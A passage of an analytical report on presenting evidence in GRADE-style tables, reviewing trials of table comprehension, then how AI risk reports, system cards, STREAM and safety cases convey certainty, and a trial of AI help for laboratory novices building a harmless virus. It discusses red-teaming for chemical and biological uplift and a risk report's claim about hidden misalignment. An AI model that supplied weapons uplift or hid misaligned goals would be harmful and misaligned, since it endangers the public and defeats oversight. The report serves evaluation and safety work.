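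When asked to quantify a risk or a difference in risk, fewer than 35% of readers given the adapted American table answered correctly, compared with more than 85% of those given one of the two GRADE tables. A table can therefore look like a summary of findings and contain real results, yet leave most trained readers unable to say how large the effect is.

Readers were more satisfied with tables that gave absolute differences and the number needed to treat, which is how many people must receive an intervention to prevent one case. For low-risk travellers, 9 fewer clots per 1,000 means that 111 people must wear stockings to prevent one. Readers also liked narrative rows for evidence that the reviewers could not combine into one number. This matters for subjects where such evidence is common, but the finding is only about satisfaction, and the 2010 workshop is a reason not to assume that satisfied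 readers understood the tables.

Of the 179 people randomized, 50 (28%) did not finish. If people quit because their table was confusing, the scores of those who remained would be too high, especially for the worst table. The true gap between the tables could then be wider than reported.

People who tested a more complicated table also wanted an interpretation of the findings. For *Development of the summary of findings table for network meta-analysis*, Yepes-Nuñez and colleagues (2019) interviewed 32 people over four rounds about a format for reviews that compare several treatments at once. The version that users found highly acceptable included the effects, certainty ratings, a ranking of the treatments and an interpretation of the findings.

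### Summaries for patients and a guideline panel in Kenya

Most readers in these trials were professionals, but Santesso, Rader and colleagues (2015) tested plain-language summaries on members of the public. According to Carrasco-Labra and colleagues, 53% of participants understood the content when the text gave the effect and its certainty in both words and numbers, compared with 18% when it used words alone.

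A more attractive presentation doesn't necessarily improve understanding. Buljan and colleagues (2018), whose trials Sharp and colleagues include, gave 99 patient representatives either an infographic or a plain-language summary. Both groups had a median of 7 correct answers out of 10, although the infographic scored 33 points out of 50 for reading experience and the summary only 22.5. In a parallel trial with 64 doctors, the median was 8 out of 10 whether they read the infographic, the summary or the scientific abstract.

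The least encouraging result for GRADE tables comes from Kenya. Opiyo and colleagues (2013) studied 70 people at a workshop convened to write guidelines on newborn care, feeding and hand hygiene. Most were paediatricians, medical officers or nurses, and a few were government or clinical officers. A month before the workshop, they received evidence packs containing a systematic review alone, a review with summary-of-findings tables, or a "graded-entry" version that began with a short summary and then gave the detail.

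Readers given the tables had 0.59 times the odds of answering correctly compared with readers given the review alone (confidence interval 0.32 to 1.07). For the graded-entry version, the odds ratio was 0.66 (0.36 to 1.21). The best estimates suggest worse understanding, but the intervals also allow for no effect or a slight improvement. However, readers rated the graded-entry version as clearer and more accessible.

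It isn't clear why the Kenyan result differs so much from the European and online results. The Kenyan questionnaire had only two questions on understanding for each format, and some participants may have answered partly from memory. In the trial with Cochrane staff, by contrast, people looked up specific figures while the researchers waited. A table may help someone who has a question in mind more than someone who reads a pack before a meeting, but no trial has compared the two.

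Sharp and colleagues found five randomized trials up to April 2021 but could not pool the results because every team had written its own questions. They count three trials as showing better knowledge or understanding with a newer format, but one of these, the 2010 workshop trial, recorded only how well people thought they understood. The other four trials tested understanding, and two of them found an improvement. They also used the five trials and 17 qualitative studies to make 126 recommendations for presenting evidence, 116 of which have only qualitative support.

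### Finding one cell and combining two

*Comparative Analysis of Expert, Clinician, and Health Care User Interactions With Summary of Findings Tables* (Vitlov, Bralić and colleagues, 2026) compared how 40 people from Cochrane and the GRADE Working Group, 40 doctors from a hospital in Split, Croatia, and 40 health care users moved around a table. Everyone worked through the same four tables on a screen that blurred the cells. Clicking a cell revealed it and blurred the previous one, so the researchers could record which cells people opened and for how long.

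About nine in ten people answered correctly when the answer was in a single cell of a small table, and the groups did about equally well. Readers made more errors when they had to combine two cells. On the hardest question, 41 of the 120 participants (34%) gave a wrong answer, and 26% and 23% did on two other questions about the same table. Experts opened fewer irrelevant cells but still made mistakes. Their median score on that table was 5 out of 6, the same as that of health care users and one point below the doctors'.

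The error rates are probably higher than they would be on paper, because participants had to remember a number after it blurred and the question was on a separate screen. Readers of an ordinary table can glance from one cell to another. The difference in error rates between simple and combined questions is more informative, though the blurring may have widened it too.

Vitlov and colleagues recommend tables with a small set of critical outcomes, in keeping with Cochrane's limit of seven, but their results give only weak support for limiting rows. Readers of the table with seven outcomes and 42 cells answered 81% of questions correctly overall, while the questions with the fewest correct answers were about a table with four outcomes and 24 cells. The task readers had to do with the cells seems to have mattered more than the number of cells. All groups also kept opening the comments column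 when no question required it, which suggests that people look for a verbal statement of the result even when the answer is a number.

### Numbers and certainty ratings

The large gains all involve the size of an effect. Tables made much less difference on questions about certainty.

| Trial | Comparison | Correct on size of effect | Correct on certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane staff, 2010 | Table against no table | 87% against 11% (risk with stockings) | 87% against 67%, no clear difference |
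| Online trial, 2016 | New table against old | 98% against 35% (younger children), 94% against 88% (older children) | 97% against 90% (most certain result), 89% against 82% (reason for low rating) |
| Three formats, 2023 | GRADE tables against adapted American table | Over 85% against under 35% | Comparable in all three groups |

Readers of the old table already did well on these questions in 2016, which left little room for improvement, so this isn't evidence that tables fail to convey certainty. But the questions were also easy. Readers could identify the most certain result if they knew that "moderate" ranks above "low", and they could explain a low rating by finding the right note. The question about adverse events was harder because its answer combines effect and certainty, and the gain on that question was 62 points. Even so, readers of the new table could answer it by matching an option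 to a sentence in the table, without knowing that "may" signals low certainty.

None of the questions in the 2010 or 2016 trials tested whether readers knew what a rating implies. A reader could correctly report that the evidence on adverse events is rated "low" and still treat the estimate of 0.5% more events as settled, or think "low" means that the risk is low. Both trials also predate the 2017 definition of certainty, so they can't show whether readers understand that a rating depends on the chosen threshold.

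### How far the results apply to ministers and officials

Officials can probably look up a number in these tables as well as health professionals can. The Cochrane staff in the 2010 study gained more from the table than any other group in these trials, and they included administrators and marketing people, whose work is closer to an official's than to a doctor's. The health care users in Split answered single-cell questions as well as the experts did. Those users were well educated and could read English and use an online platform, but the same is true of most officials.

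Ministers have to weigh a benefit in one row against a harm in another, and seldom need just a single number. They also have to keep in mind that the benefit and the harm may have different certainty ratings. Vitlov and colleagues' participants made most of their mistakes on tasks of this kind, and people who produce such tables for a living made them too. An official who briefs a minister can combine the rows beforehand, or the table's author can do it in a plain-language column, but either may get it wrong, and the minister will not see the error.

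There is little direct evidence on policymakers. In the Kenyan trial, the odds ratio for understanding among policymakers with the tables was 1.5 (confidence interval 0.15 to 15), so the tables could have cut their odds of a correct answer by more than four fifths or multiplied them by fifteen. The 2023 trial included policymakers, but if its 129 participants were spread evenly across five kinds of work and three formats, each combination would have fewer than nine people.

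Sharp and colleagues also list two sets of interviews with 18 people each, one with policymakers and health managers about short summaries, and the other with public-health decision-makers about a four-page summary that included a GRADE table. Interviews like these can show what confuses readers, but not how many readers a different format would help.

All the tables in the trials were medical. Readers could picture a child with diarrhoea or a passenger with a blood clot, and most outcomes were given as the share of people who had some event. A row on simulated cyberattacks would have unfamiliar units and might have no comparison group, so there is good reason to test such a table on officials before relying on it.

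No trial measured decisions. In the closest item from the 2016 trial, participants rated whether the information was "presented in a way that would help me making a decision". The new table scored 5.6 out of 7 and the old one 5.1, a small difference in how participants felt about making a decision. In an earlier study with the same blurred screens, Vitlov's group found that medical students often struggled to make a recommendation from complex results, but the study did not compare the table with any other format. The Kenyan participants were about to write real guidelines, but they answered the questionnaires before the panel discussed its recommendations, so their answers can't show whether the tables changed any recommendations.

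## How AI risk reports present their evidence now

International panels and the companies that build AI models both publish long reports on AI risk. They write mostly in prose and have different ways of telling readers how far to trust a finding.

### Two international assessments

The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of a summit of governments at Bletchley Park in 2023. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February 2026, with guidance from more than 100 experts. It covers general-purpose AI and groups eight risks under the headings of malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. A list near the front describes seven developments since the first edition. Each entry states the finding in a sentence or two, then gives a few supporting facts. The executive summary follows, and then the chapters.

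The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) followed in July. It has 40 authors and covers more topics, including benefits, culture and children's rights. The second chapter presents eight main takeaways, most of them headed by a full sentence. The third gives key points in seven domains, and the last chapter opens with a list of evidence gaps.

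That list takes up less than a page and comes after 18 pages of findings by domain. Someone who looks up education, which starts on page 31, has to turn to page 45 to learn what researchers don't know. In a GRADE table, an outcome that nobody has studied has its own row among the others.

Bengio and colleagues more often put the limits of the evidence beside the finding. They write that the use of AI for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images is well documented, but that systematic data on how common and how severe these harms are remain limited. This combines two findings with different certainty: an existence claim, that these harms occur, and a finding about their frequency. A GRADE table would give them separate rows, and the frequency row would be nearly empty.

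Neither executive summary rates the certainty of individual findings, so readers have to infer it from the wording. The United Nations summary uses "may" in different ways. It says AI-assisted screening of research literature "may have reduced workloads" by roughly 60% in some settings, which is a past measurement. It also says AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, "may lead to" large economic benefits, which is a forecast. In GRADE's standard wording, "may" signals low certainty, but here it could equally mean that the effect varies from place to place or hasn't happened yet. The same summary reports a more than tenfold increase in the speed of materials discovery in automated chemistry laboratories without any hedge, perhaps because the evidence is stronger or because a different person drafted the sentence.

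The February report says that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests "could not rule out" that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This could mean that the models were dangerous or that the tests were too weak to tell. A summary-of-findings table would separate the two possibilities by showing the size of the effect and its confidence interval. A wide interval around a small effect would suggest a weak test, while a narrow interval around a large effect would suggest a dangerous model.

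The reports also express similar evidence in ways that are hard to compare. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI agents can reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. The UN panel cites one study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. The figures are compatible, since growth from under 10 minutes to about 30 in a year means a doubling time of less than about eight months, but readers have to calculate this themselves. Neither summary gives the success rate that counts as being able to complete a task, which a table row would need to define its outcome.

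Neither report's contributors had to agree on everything. The UN panel describes a "broad consensus among its members" and doesn't expect anyone to endorse every point. The chair of the February report takes final responsibility for it, and the advisory panel nominated by governments and international organisations gave only technical feedback. These are sensible ways to finish a long document, but readers can't see which findings the experts disputed. Forty people can also agree that the evidence on a question is poor, so consensus doesn't imply certainty.

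The agreement between the two reports is weaker confirmation than it looks because some of the same people worked on both. Yoshua Bengio chairs the first report and co-chairs the panel behind the second, and two senior advisers to the first, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, also sit on that panel. The panel plans short briefs on single themes and, according to a United Nations press release (2026), a first comprehensive report in 2027. The comprehensive report would be a natural place to introduce ratings for individual findings.

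### A tutoring experiment as a table

A box in the UN report shows how prose can leave out a figure. It describes an experiment in Türkiye in which school pupils practised mathematics with AI. Pupils with an unrestricted chatbot did 48% better in practice than pupils without AI, and pupils with a version designed for tutoring did 127% better. Later, without the AI, those who had used the unrestricted chatbot "underperformed", but the box gives no figure for this.

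The figure is in the original paper, *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025). The researchers gave nearly a thousand high-school pupils either one of two assistants built on OpenAI's GPT-4 or no AI. On an exam taken without AI, pupils who had practised with the unrestricted assistant scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. The tutoring version gave hints instead of answers, and these safeguards largely prevented the loss.

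| Outcome | Average mark without AI | Unrestricted chatbot | Chatbot with tutoring safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with AI available | At most 44% of full marks (inferred) | 48% higher | 127% higher |
| Exam, without AI | Not inferable from the percentages | 17% lower | Loss largely prevented |

The exam row matters most because schools set practice problems to help pupils learn, and the exam is the better measure of whether they did. In GRADE's terms, the practice score is indirect evidence about learning, much as symptomless clots are indirect evidence about fatal ones. The box gives precise numbers for practice scores but only a single word for exam results. An author filling in the exam row would have noticed that the numbers were missing.

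The baseline column is also useful. A rise of 127% means that pupils with AI averaged 2.27 times the mark of pupils without it. Nobody can score more than full marks, so the pupils without AI must have averaged no more than 44% during practice. They found the problems hard, which helps explain the large gains.

Readers can't compare the 48% gain with the 17% loss without both baselines, because each is a percentage of a different average score. If pupils without AI averaged 30 marks in practice and 60 in the exam, the unrestricted chatbot would have raised practice scores by about 14 marks and lowered exam scores by about 10. If the exam average were 30, it would have lowered exam scores by only about 5.

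A finished row would also need confidence intervals and a certainty rating. Bastani and colleagues assigned classes at random, so the evidence would start at high certainty. Raters would then have to choose which claim they were rating. For a claim about similar pupils using the same software, they would probably keep the rating at high or lower it by one level. They would have more reason to lower it for a claim about other countries, other subjects or the chatbots of 2026.

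### What lies behind a system card's conclusion

Developers report a model's tests, risks and safeguards in their own format, the system card. Anthropic published one with Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. Anthropic's policy sets two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. It has CB-2 capabilities if it can replace the scarce, world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would need to develop new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) classifies Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities.

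The first half of that conclusion is partly a decision. Anthropic "treats" the model as having CB-1 capabilities, and explains in the card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model passes this threshold. The company assumes that it does and applies the matching safeguards. This is a reasonable precaution, but it combines a judgement about the evidence with a decision about safeguards, which GRADE keeps separate.

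The second half depends on Anthropic's statement that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the tests and did not improve on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Readers have to open the Mythos 5.1 card to see what those weaknesses were, and there Anthropic in turn compares many results with those of Claude Mythos 5.

For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic relied on several exercises with people, including red teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from a model so that the developer can learn what it would provide. The experts scored the model's uplift (the improvement in a person's performance from using the AI) from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search, to 4, for rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. Most of the exercises used an earlier version of the model without its usual safeguards, so that refusals would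 not hide what it could do.

| Exercise with Mythos 5.1 | Participants | Result | Bearing on CB-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry red teaming | 3 experts | Two found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist; one gave it 0 | Below the threshold |
| Biology red teaming | A panel of experts | Median uplift score of 2 | Below the threshold |
| Planning a defence against a crop disease | 2 teams with a plant specialist and 3 with a general microbiologist, all using AI | Graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart | Suggests that AI can replace some expertise |
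| Attempt to design a harmful agent | Anthropic's own science fellows | Plans only marginally feasible | Below the threshold |

CB-2 is about whether AI can replace scarce specialists, and in the crop-disease exercise the strongest team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic agrees with Frontier Design Group, which ran the exercise, that generalists largely overcame the gap in expertise, although specialists were still better at spotting minor technical problems. Seven of nine participants thought they could not have finished the task without the model. But no team worked without AI, so the exercise can't show how much the model added, and planning a defense against a crop disease is a different task from developing a weapon.

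Anthropic resolved the conflict by treating certain weaknesses as disqualifying. Mythos 5.1 had few original ideas, showed poor strategic judgement, was badly calibrated on technical matters and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. Reviewers found order-of-magnitude scaling errors and figures that turned out to be guesses. If a specialist's job requires all these abilities, a model that lacks one of them can't do the job, however high its other scores are. By the same reasoning, it may be enough for Anthropic that Opus 5.5 failed to improve on "several" of the weaknesses, even if it improved on others.

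The reasoning is plausible, but the evidence comes from very few people. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside analysis on the forum LessWrong, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2 but notes that the human evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts. No expert gave the model a 4. Even with a fair sample of ten, that result would be compatible with about a quarter of all similar experts giving a 4. One person's score can also change the average considerably. The chemistry scores were 3, 3 and 0, which have a median of 3 and an average of 2.

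Automated tests provided some further evidence. In one, Anthropic compared the model with 57 skilled people at designing RNA sequences. The reviewers suspect that the model got too little computing time to show what it could do, and estimate that the humans had 2 to 10 times its resources. Their own figures imply a wider gap. Two to three hours of a scientist's time at $150 to $250 an hour costs $300 to $750, which is 6 to 15 times the $50 cost of the model's allowance of text. The model also had a graphics processor, which would narrow the gap somewhat. If the reviewers are right, the score understates the model's ability and could make the model seem safer than it is.

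Their strongest complaint is that no outside body checked the conclusion. Outsiders helped to build and run the tests, but Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of its conclusion about Mythos 5.1's chemical and biological risks. A reader could easily miss the lack of an outside check on Opus 5.5, because Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names Frontier Design and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, as external testers. But METR (2026) examined whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and did not set out to verify any of the company's thresholds. Anthropic could also review and edit the summary before METR signed off on the final text. A table with a row for each outcome would have shown which rows METR's work supported.

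The certainty rating for the CB-2 row is less clear. GRADE usually rates unsystematic observations as very low certainty, and a handful of expert scores without a control group looks close to that. But the outside reviewers, who have no evident reason to flatter the company, think the conclusion is likely to be right. A rater might justify "low" by arguing that the model's errors were frequent and that experts saw them directly. Readers would learn more from either rating than from the executive summary's unqualified statement that the model lacks the capability.

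### STREAM and the missing reasons

Many of these complaints are about reporting, which outsiders have tried to standardise. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives developers a checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, based on consultation with 23 experts from governments, universities, companies and civil society. It covers the threat that a test is relevant to, how the testers built and scored it, how they drew out the model's best performance, the scores of the model and of a human or other baseline, and how the developer interpreted the results.

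The first five parts require facts such as the number of questions, the exact model version, the safeguards active during testing and the number of runs. Developers must also state, before giving their conclusions, which test results, if any, would "rule in" or "rule out" a worrying capability. The sixth part has five requirements. The examples in the right-hand column below illustrate what each requirement would mean for a conclusion about CB-2.

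| STREAM requirement on interpretation | What a developer might write |
|---|---|
| State the overall conclusion and connect it to the evidence | Why the experts' low scores outweighed the crop-disease exercise |
| Give conditions that would prove the conclusion wrong, and say whether the developer registered them beforehand | "We would have reversed our conclusion if half the experts had given a 4" |
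| Predict performance in the near future | Whether the next model is likely to cross the threshold |
| State how long staff had to interpret the results before release | The number of days between the last result and the launch |
| Describe notable disagreements about interpretation | Why one chemist found the model useless and two found it expert |

The second requirement is probably the most demanding. Anthropic lists weaknesses to explain why the model did not cross CB-2, but a company could find some weakness in almost any model. If it specifies beforehand how bad the weaknesses must be to keep a model below the threshold, outsiders can see whether it later changes that standard. A Cochrane review's protocol is a milder safeguard of the same kind, but a GRADE table has no cell for what finding would change its conclusions.

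The third and fourth requirements suit a field where a product may be out of date within months. Medical reviewers have little reason to forecast a drug's next version, because the drug is the same substance five years after its trial. AI developers also test under commercial deadlines, and a conclusion staff reached in two days deserves more suspicion than one they had a month to debate.

McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM to assess the quality of reporting, so a developer could satisfy every item by fully reporting a poor test. Their main checklist also covers benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a score), whereas the CB-2 conclusion for Mythos 5.1 depended mostly on expert red teaming. For studies of human uplift, they offer only preliminary guidance in an appendix. A card could therefore follow the checklist closely for its automated tests and still contain little about the evidence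 that determined its conclusion.

They suggest a way to report a test when publishing it in full might help someone build a weapon, a problem that Cochrane reviewers rarely face. The developer would leave out the sensitive details, give them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in the report. A GRADE explanation could do the same by noting that a named outsider had seen the withheld evidence and agreed with the rating.

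### How safety cases express confidence

Unlike a system card, which collects results, a safety case is an argument for a top claim, such as "deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Its writers break that claim into smaller ones until each can be checked directly against the evidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) works through an example whose top claim has two parts, that the system does not give attackers significant help with conventional cyberattacks and that it does not create a risk of new kinds of attack.

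Top claims are usually all-or-nothing, so Barrett and colleagues ask how confident a decision-maker should be that they are true. They distinguish the probability stated in a claim, such as "there is at most a 1% chance of serious harm", from the confidence that the argument for the claim is sound. They compare this confidence to the track record of a weather forecaster whose forecasts of sunshine are wrong one time in 20. GRADE's certainty ratings rely on nearly the same distinction, and in both systems authors can usually be more confident if they make a weaker claim.

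The arithmetic is discouraging. Barrett and colleagues took a fragment of a safety case with only seven components, all of which had to hold for the claim to hold. If the components are independent, their probabilities multiply:

confidence in the claim = 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95

For 95% confidence in the claim, confidence in each of the seven components would need to be 99.3%. A second method, which adds up the doubts, gives almost the same answer, since seven doubts of 0.7% come to 4.9%. With 95% confidence in each component, confidence in the claim would fall to about 70%. A full safety case has many more components, and with 50 at 99.3% each, confidence would again be around 70%.

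Few people can justify saying they are 99.3% sure how hackers will behave in the future. To make such estimates more reproducible, Barrett and colleagues used language models in place of the experts in a Delphi exercise, which collects and revises expert estimates over several rounds. Others can repeat the procedure and get similar numbers, but a group of similar models might repeat the same mistake every time. Barrett and colleagues conclude that confidence is difficult to quantify and that much of the benefit of trying comes from the doubts people discover along the way.

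The calculation changes when several arguments support the same claim and any one of them would be enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has roughly this structure. It claims that a severe and hidden kind of misalignment, meaning goals or tendencies at odds with what the developer intended, is "very unlikely". It supports this with four claims, two that use the word "unlikely" and two that use only "somewhat unlikely". Four moderate reasons can add up to a strong one if they are independent, but they may add up to little more than one moderate reason if they all depend on the same tests. Readers can't tell which is the case from the wording alone.

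The executives who decide on a release may have little technical background, so Barrett and colleagues recommend showing them confidence visually where possible. A one-page summary could show the top claim and the two claims below it, with a level of confidence marked on each, so that readers can quickly see where the argument is weakest. But readers might like the picture without understanding the case any better, as happened with the medical infographics. It would be safer to print the combined confidence at the top, so that readers don't have to multiply the separate levels themselves, and to state the main doubt in a sentence below it.

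### What each format would lose in a GRADE table

Each of these formats has something that GRADE's standard columns don't hold.

| Format | What a GRADE table leaves out | What a GRADE table would add |
|---|---|---|
| International assessments | Background, causes, scenarios and forecasts | A rating and its reasons beside each finding, and rows for outcomes without evidence |
| System cards | The company's thresholds, its safeguards and its decision | A common scale of certainty, and a separation between evidence and decision |
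| STREAM | The model's version, testing conditions, predictions and results that would change the conclusion | An estimate of effect for people, and a judgement on the evidence as a whole |
| Safety cases | The steps from the evidence to the claim, and how one failure affects the rest | The size of each effect, the number of participants and the reasons for doubt in a standard order |

Some of the omissions are easy to repair. An explanation under the table can name the model's version or the result that would reverse a rating. The structure of a safety case is harder to include, because the layout of a GRADE table doesn't show how rows depend on each other, such as when the third row is irrelevant if the first is wrong. For a claim that depends on a chain of steps, a diagram shows these links better, and the table can supply the evidence for each step.

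The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that a network of nine countries and the European Union agrees that evaluators should report each test separately, state uncertainties explicitly and make the main findings clear to people without technical training. The network's members disagree on how flexible report templates should be, because the tests vary so much. GRADE's narrative rows suggest a compromise in which the columns for the outcome, the certainty and the reasons could stay the same for every risk, while the effect cell can hold a risk ratio, a success rate or a sentence.

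## A trial of AI help for laboratory novices as a table row

The AI evidence that most resembles a drug trial is an experiment with beginners in a biology laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomized 153 people to attempt a series of tasks with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Together the tasks model how someone would build a virus from its genetic sequence, though the trial used a harmless one. AI models had started to outscore experts on written biology tests, and the researchers wanted to know whether that ability helps novices do the work by hand.

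Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. About four in five were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being randomly assigned to the AI group (77 people) or the internet group (76 people). The AI group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks. Participants knew which group they were in, but the staff who assessed their samples did not.

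The main outcome, which the researchers registered before the trial, was completing three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting) to predict these rates. The median forecast was 27% with AI and 12% without.

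### Turning nine completions into a row

The risk ratio is 4/77 divided by 5/76, or 0.79, and Hong and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. At the internet group's rate of 66 completions per 1,000 novices, this means 14 fewer completions per 1,000 with AI (50 fewer to 107 more). Completion is the unwanted outcome, so fewer completions are reassuring.

With so few completions, the interval depends noticeably on the method. A common textbook formula, which uses the logarithm of the ratio, gives 0.22 to 2.83, or 51 fewer to 120 more per 1,000. Hong and colleagues also calculated the difference between the groups directly, which gives an interval of 99 fewer to 69 more.

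The direct calculation can give a fall of 99 from a baseline of 66 because it allows for error in the baseline too. Five people out of 76 are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 15%. GRADE's usual arithmetic fixes the baseline at 66, which also raises the top of the interval, because a ratio as high as 2.62 is most plausible if the true baseline was lower than 66. The direct interval is therefore the better guide to what happened in this trial. An author who prints the GRADE version should add an explanation that the baseline is based on five people.

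### The estimate for a typical task

Participants also did a preliminary pipetting task and a measurement task outside the core sequence. The counts below follow from the percentages, ratios and differences that Hong and colleagues report.

| Task | Completed with AI (of 77) | Completed without AI (of 76) | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 63 | 59 | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
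| Cell culture | 53 | 42 | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 12 | 14 | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 14 | 9 | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 8 | 5 | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 4 | 5 | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks but slightly worse on the core sequence. People could attempt virus production only after succeeding at cell culture, so anyone who managed both cloning and virus production had completed the whole sequence. In the AI group, 12 people managed the cloning and 14 produced the virus, but only four did both. In the internet group, 14 managed the cloning, nine produced the virus and five did both. If one more person in the AI group had done both, the ratio would have been 0.99, and with two more it would have been 1.18.

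Hong and colleagues also ran an unplanned analysis that pooled all five tasks. Their statistical model estimates an effect for each task but pulls the estimates towards one another, because it assumes that AI's effects on related tasks are similar. It also allows for differences in skill between participants. For a typical task of this kind, the estimated ratio is 1.42, with a 95% credible interval (the range that contains the true value with 95% probability, if the model is right) from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability that AI helps at all is 85.5%. The upper limit of the interval matches the one for the core sequence by coincidence.

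The same model gives a ratio of 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) for the core sequence, which is also above 1, so the two rows do not show that AI helps with single tasks but not with a whole sequence. They fall on opposite sides of 1 mainly because the raw ratio uses only nine completions, whereas the model also uses results from every task.

The pooled figure is reliable only if AI has similar effects across tasks. The models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture but often made mistakes on the cloning task. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* quotes Joe Torres, one of the researchers, as saying that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". If AI helps with some tasks and hinders others, an average can hide the task that stops people from finishing.

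The pooled ratio also has no baseline of its own. Without AI, success ranged from 66 per 1,000 on the RNA measurement to 776 per 1,000 on pipetting, and multiplying the pipetting rate by 1.42 gives an impossible 1,102 successes per 1,000 people. A table author could use the baseline from cloning, the middle task of the five, where 184 per 1,000 succeeded without AI. The row would then show 77 more successes per 1,000 (48 fewer to 298 more), with an explanation of where the 184 came from.

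### Rating different claims from the same trial

Raters have little reason to lower the certainty for risk of bias. Twenty-five people dropped out or missed too many sessions, but they were spread almost evenly between the groups, and leaving them out changes the ratio only from 0.79 to 0.80. The researchers lowered the pass mark for virus production after the trial, but before they knew who had used AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a seat on the advisory board that authorized publication. The researchers had registered the main outcome in advance, which limits how much the Forum's involvement could matter.

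The main weakness is imprecision. Hong and colleagues planned the trial around completion rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it, but far fewer people succeeded. At the rate they observed without AI, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. A new trial would need at least 250 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

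But the trial still provides useful evidence about large effects. One of its senior authors, in a post published by METR (2026), gives 15 percentage points as an example of the larger uplift that a future trial might find. Both the direct interval, which ends at 6.9 points, and the GRADE version, which ends at 10.7, exclude a gain that large. They don't exclude a doubling, because doubling a rate of 6.6% adds only 6.6 points. A rater could reasonably reach the following judgements.

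| Claim | Reasons for lowering certainty | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 models made novices less likely to complete the core tasks | Imprecision, two levels: the interval includes a large fall and a large rise | Low |
| Mid-2025 models raised completion by less than 15 percentage points, if at all | Imprecision, one level: only nine people completed the tasks | Moderate |
| Models of late 2026 raise completion by less than 15 percentage points, if at all | The same imprecision, and indirectness of one or two levels because the trial used older models | Low or very low |

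The age of the models should have its own explanation because AI changes faster than the treatments GRADE was designed for. According to METR's post, developers launched four new frontier models while the trial was running. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. It reports that models from 2026 avoid several of the serious mistakes that the older ones made during the trial, and that they cope much better with poorly written questions.

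Their reanalysis of the cloning task shows how much those mistakes may have mattered. Hong and colleagues had recorded 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials. Many of them had also requested wrong ones, and only 29 people used the right materials with the right method in their last attempt. Twelve succeeded, which is 21% of the 56 but 41% of the 29. Beginners with a workable plan were therefore better at the manual work than the original figures suggested. These counts cover only the AI group, so they can't show how far ahead of the internet group it would have been with better advice.

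GRADE lowers the certainty for indirect evidence whichever direction the error is likely to take. Here there is good reason to think that current models can do more than the old ones, and the explanation should include this, because readers could take "very low" on its own to mean that the true effect is as likely to be smaller as larger. The forecasters were cautious about how much difference newer models would make, and after seeing the results they expected only 7% of the AI group to complete the core tasks if the trial were repeated in 2026.

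A brief search for later randomized trials of AI help with hands-on laboratory work, up to December 2026, found none. In November, Rodriguez and colleagues still described uplift studies with more advanced models as future work. Hong and colleagues describe earlier public studies of hands-on laboratory work as rare, and as very small, short or both, so for now the row depends on a single trial. According to METR's post, a shortage of people who can run such trials is a bigger obstacle than cost. The post lists the cost of this trial as $1.9 million, compared with $2.9 million for one set of written biology tests.

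### Outcomes that stand in for harm

The laboratory exercises measure a substitute for the harm itself, as a bone density test does for fractures. AI risk research relies on several such substitutes, and their results differ.

| Outcome | Result | Distance from an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions on virology | Novices with AI scored 28%; experts without it averaged 22% | No laboratory work |
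| Steps within the laboratory tasks | The AI group was ahead on 21 of 22 | Partial progress |
| A typical laboratory task | 1.42 times as many successes (0.74 to 2.62) | One skill |
| Three core tasks | 0.79 times as many completions (0.24 to 2.62) | Several skills, practised separately |
| An attack | No data | None |

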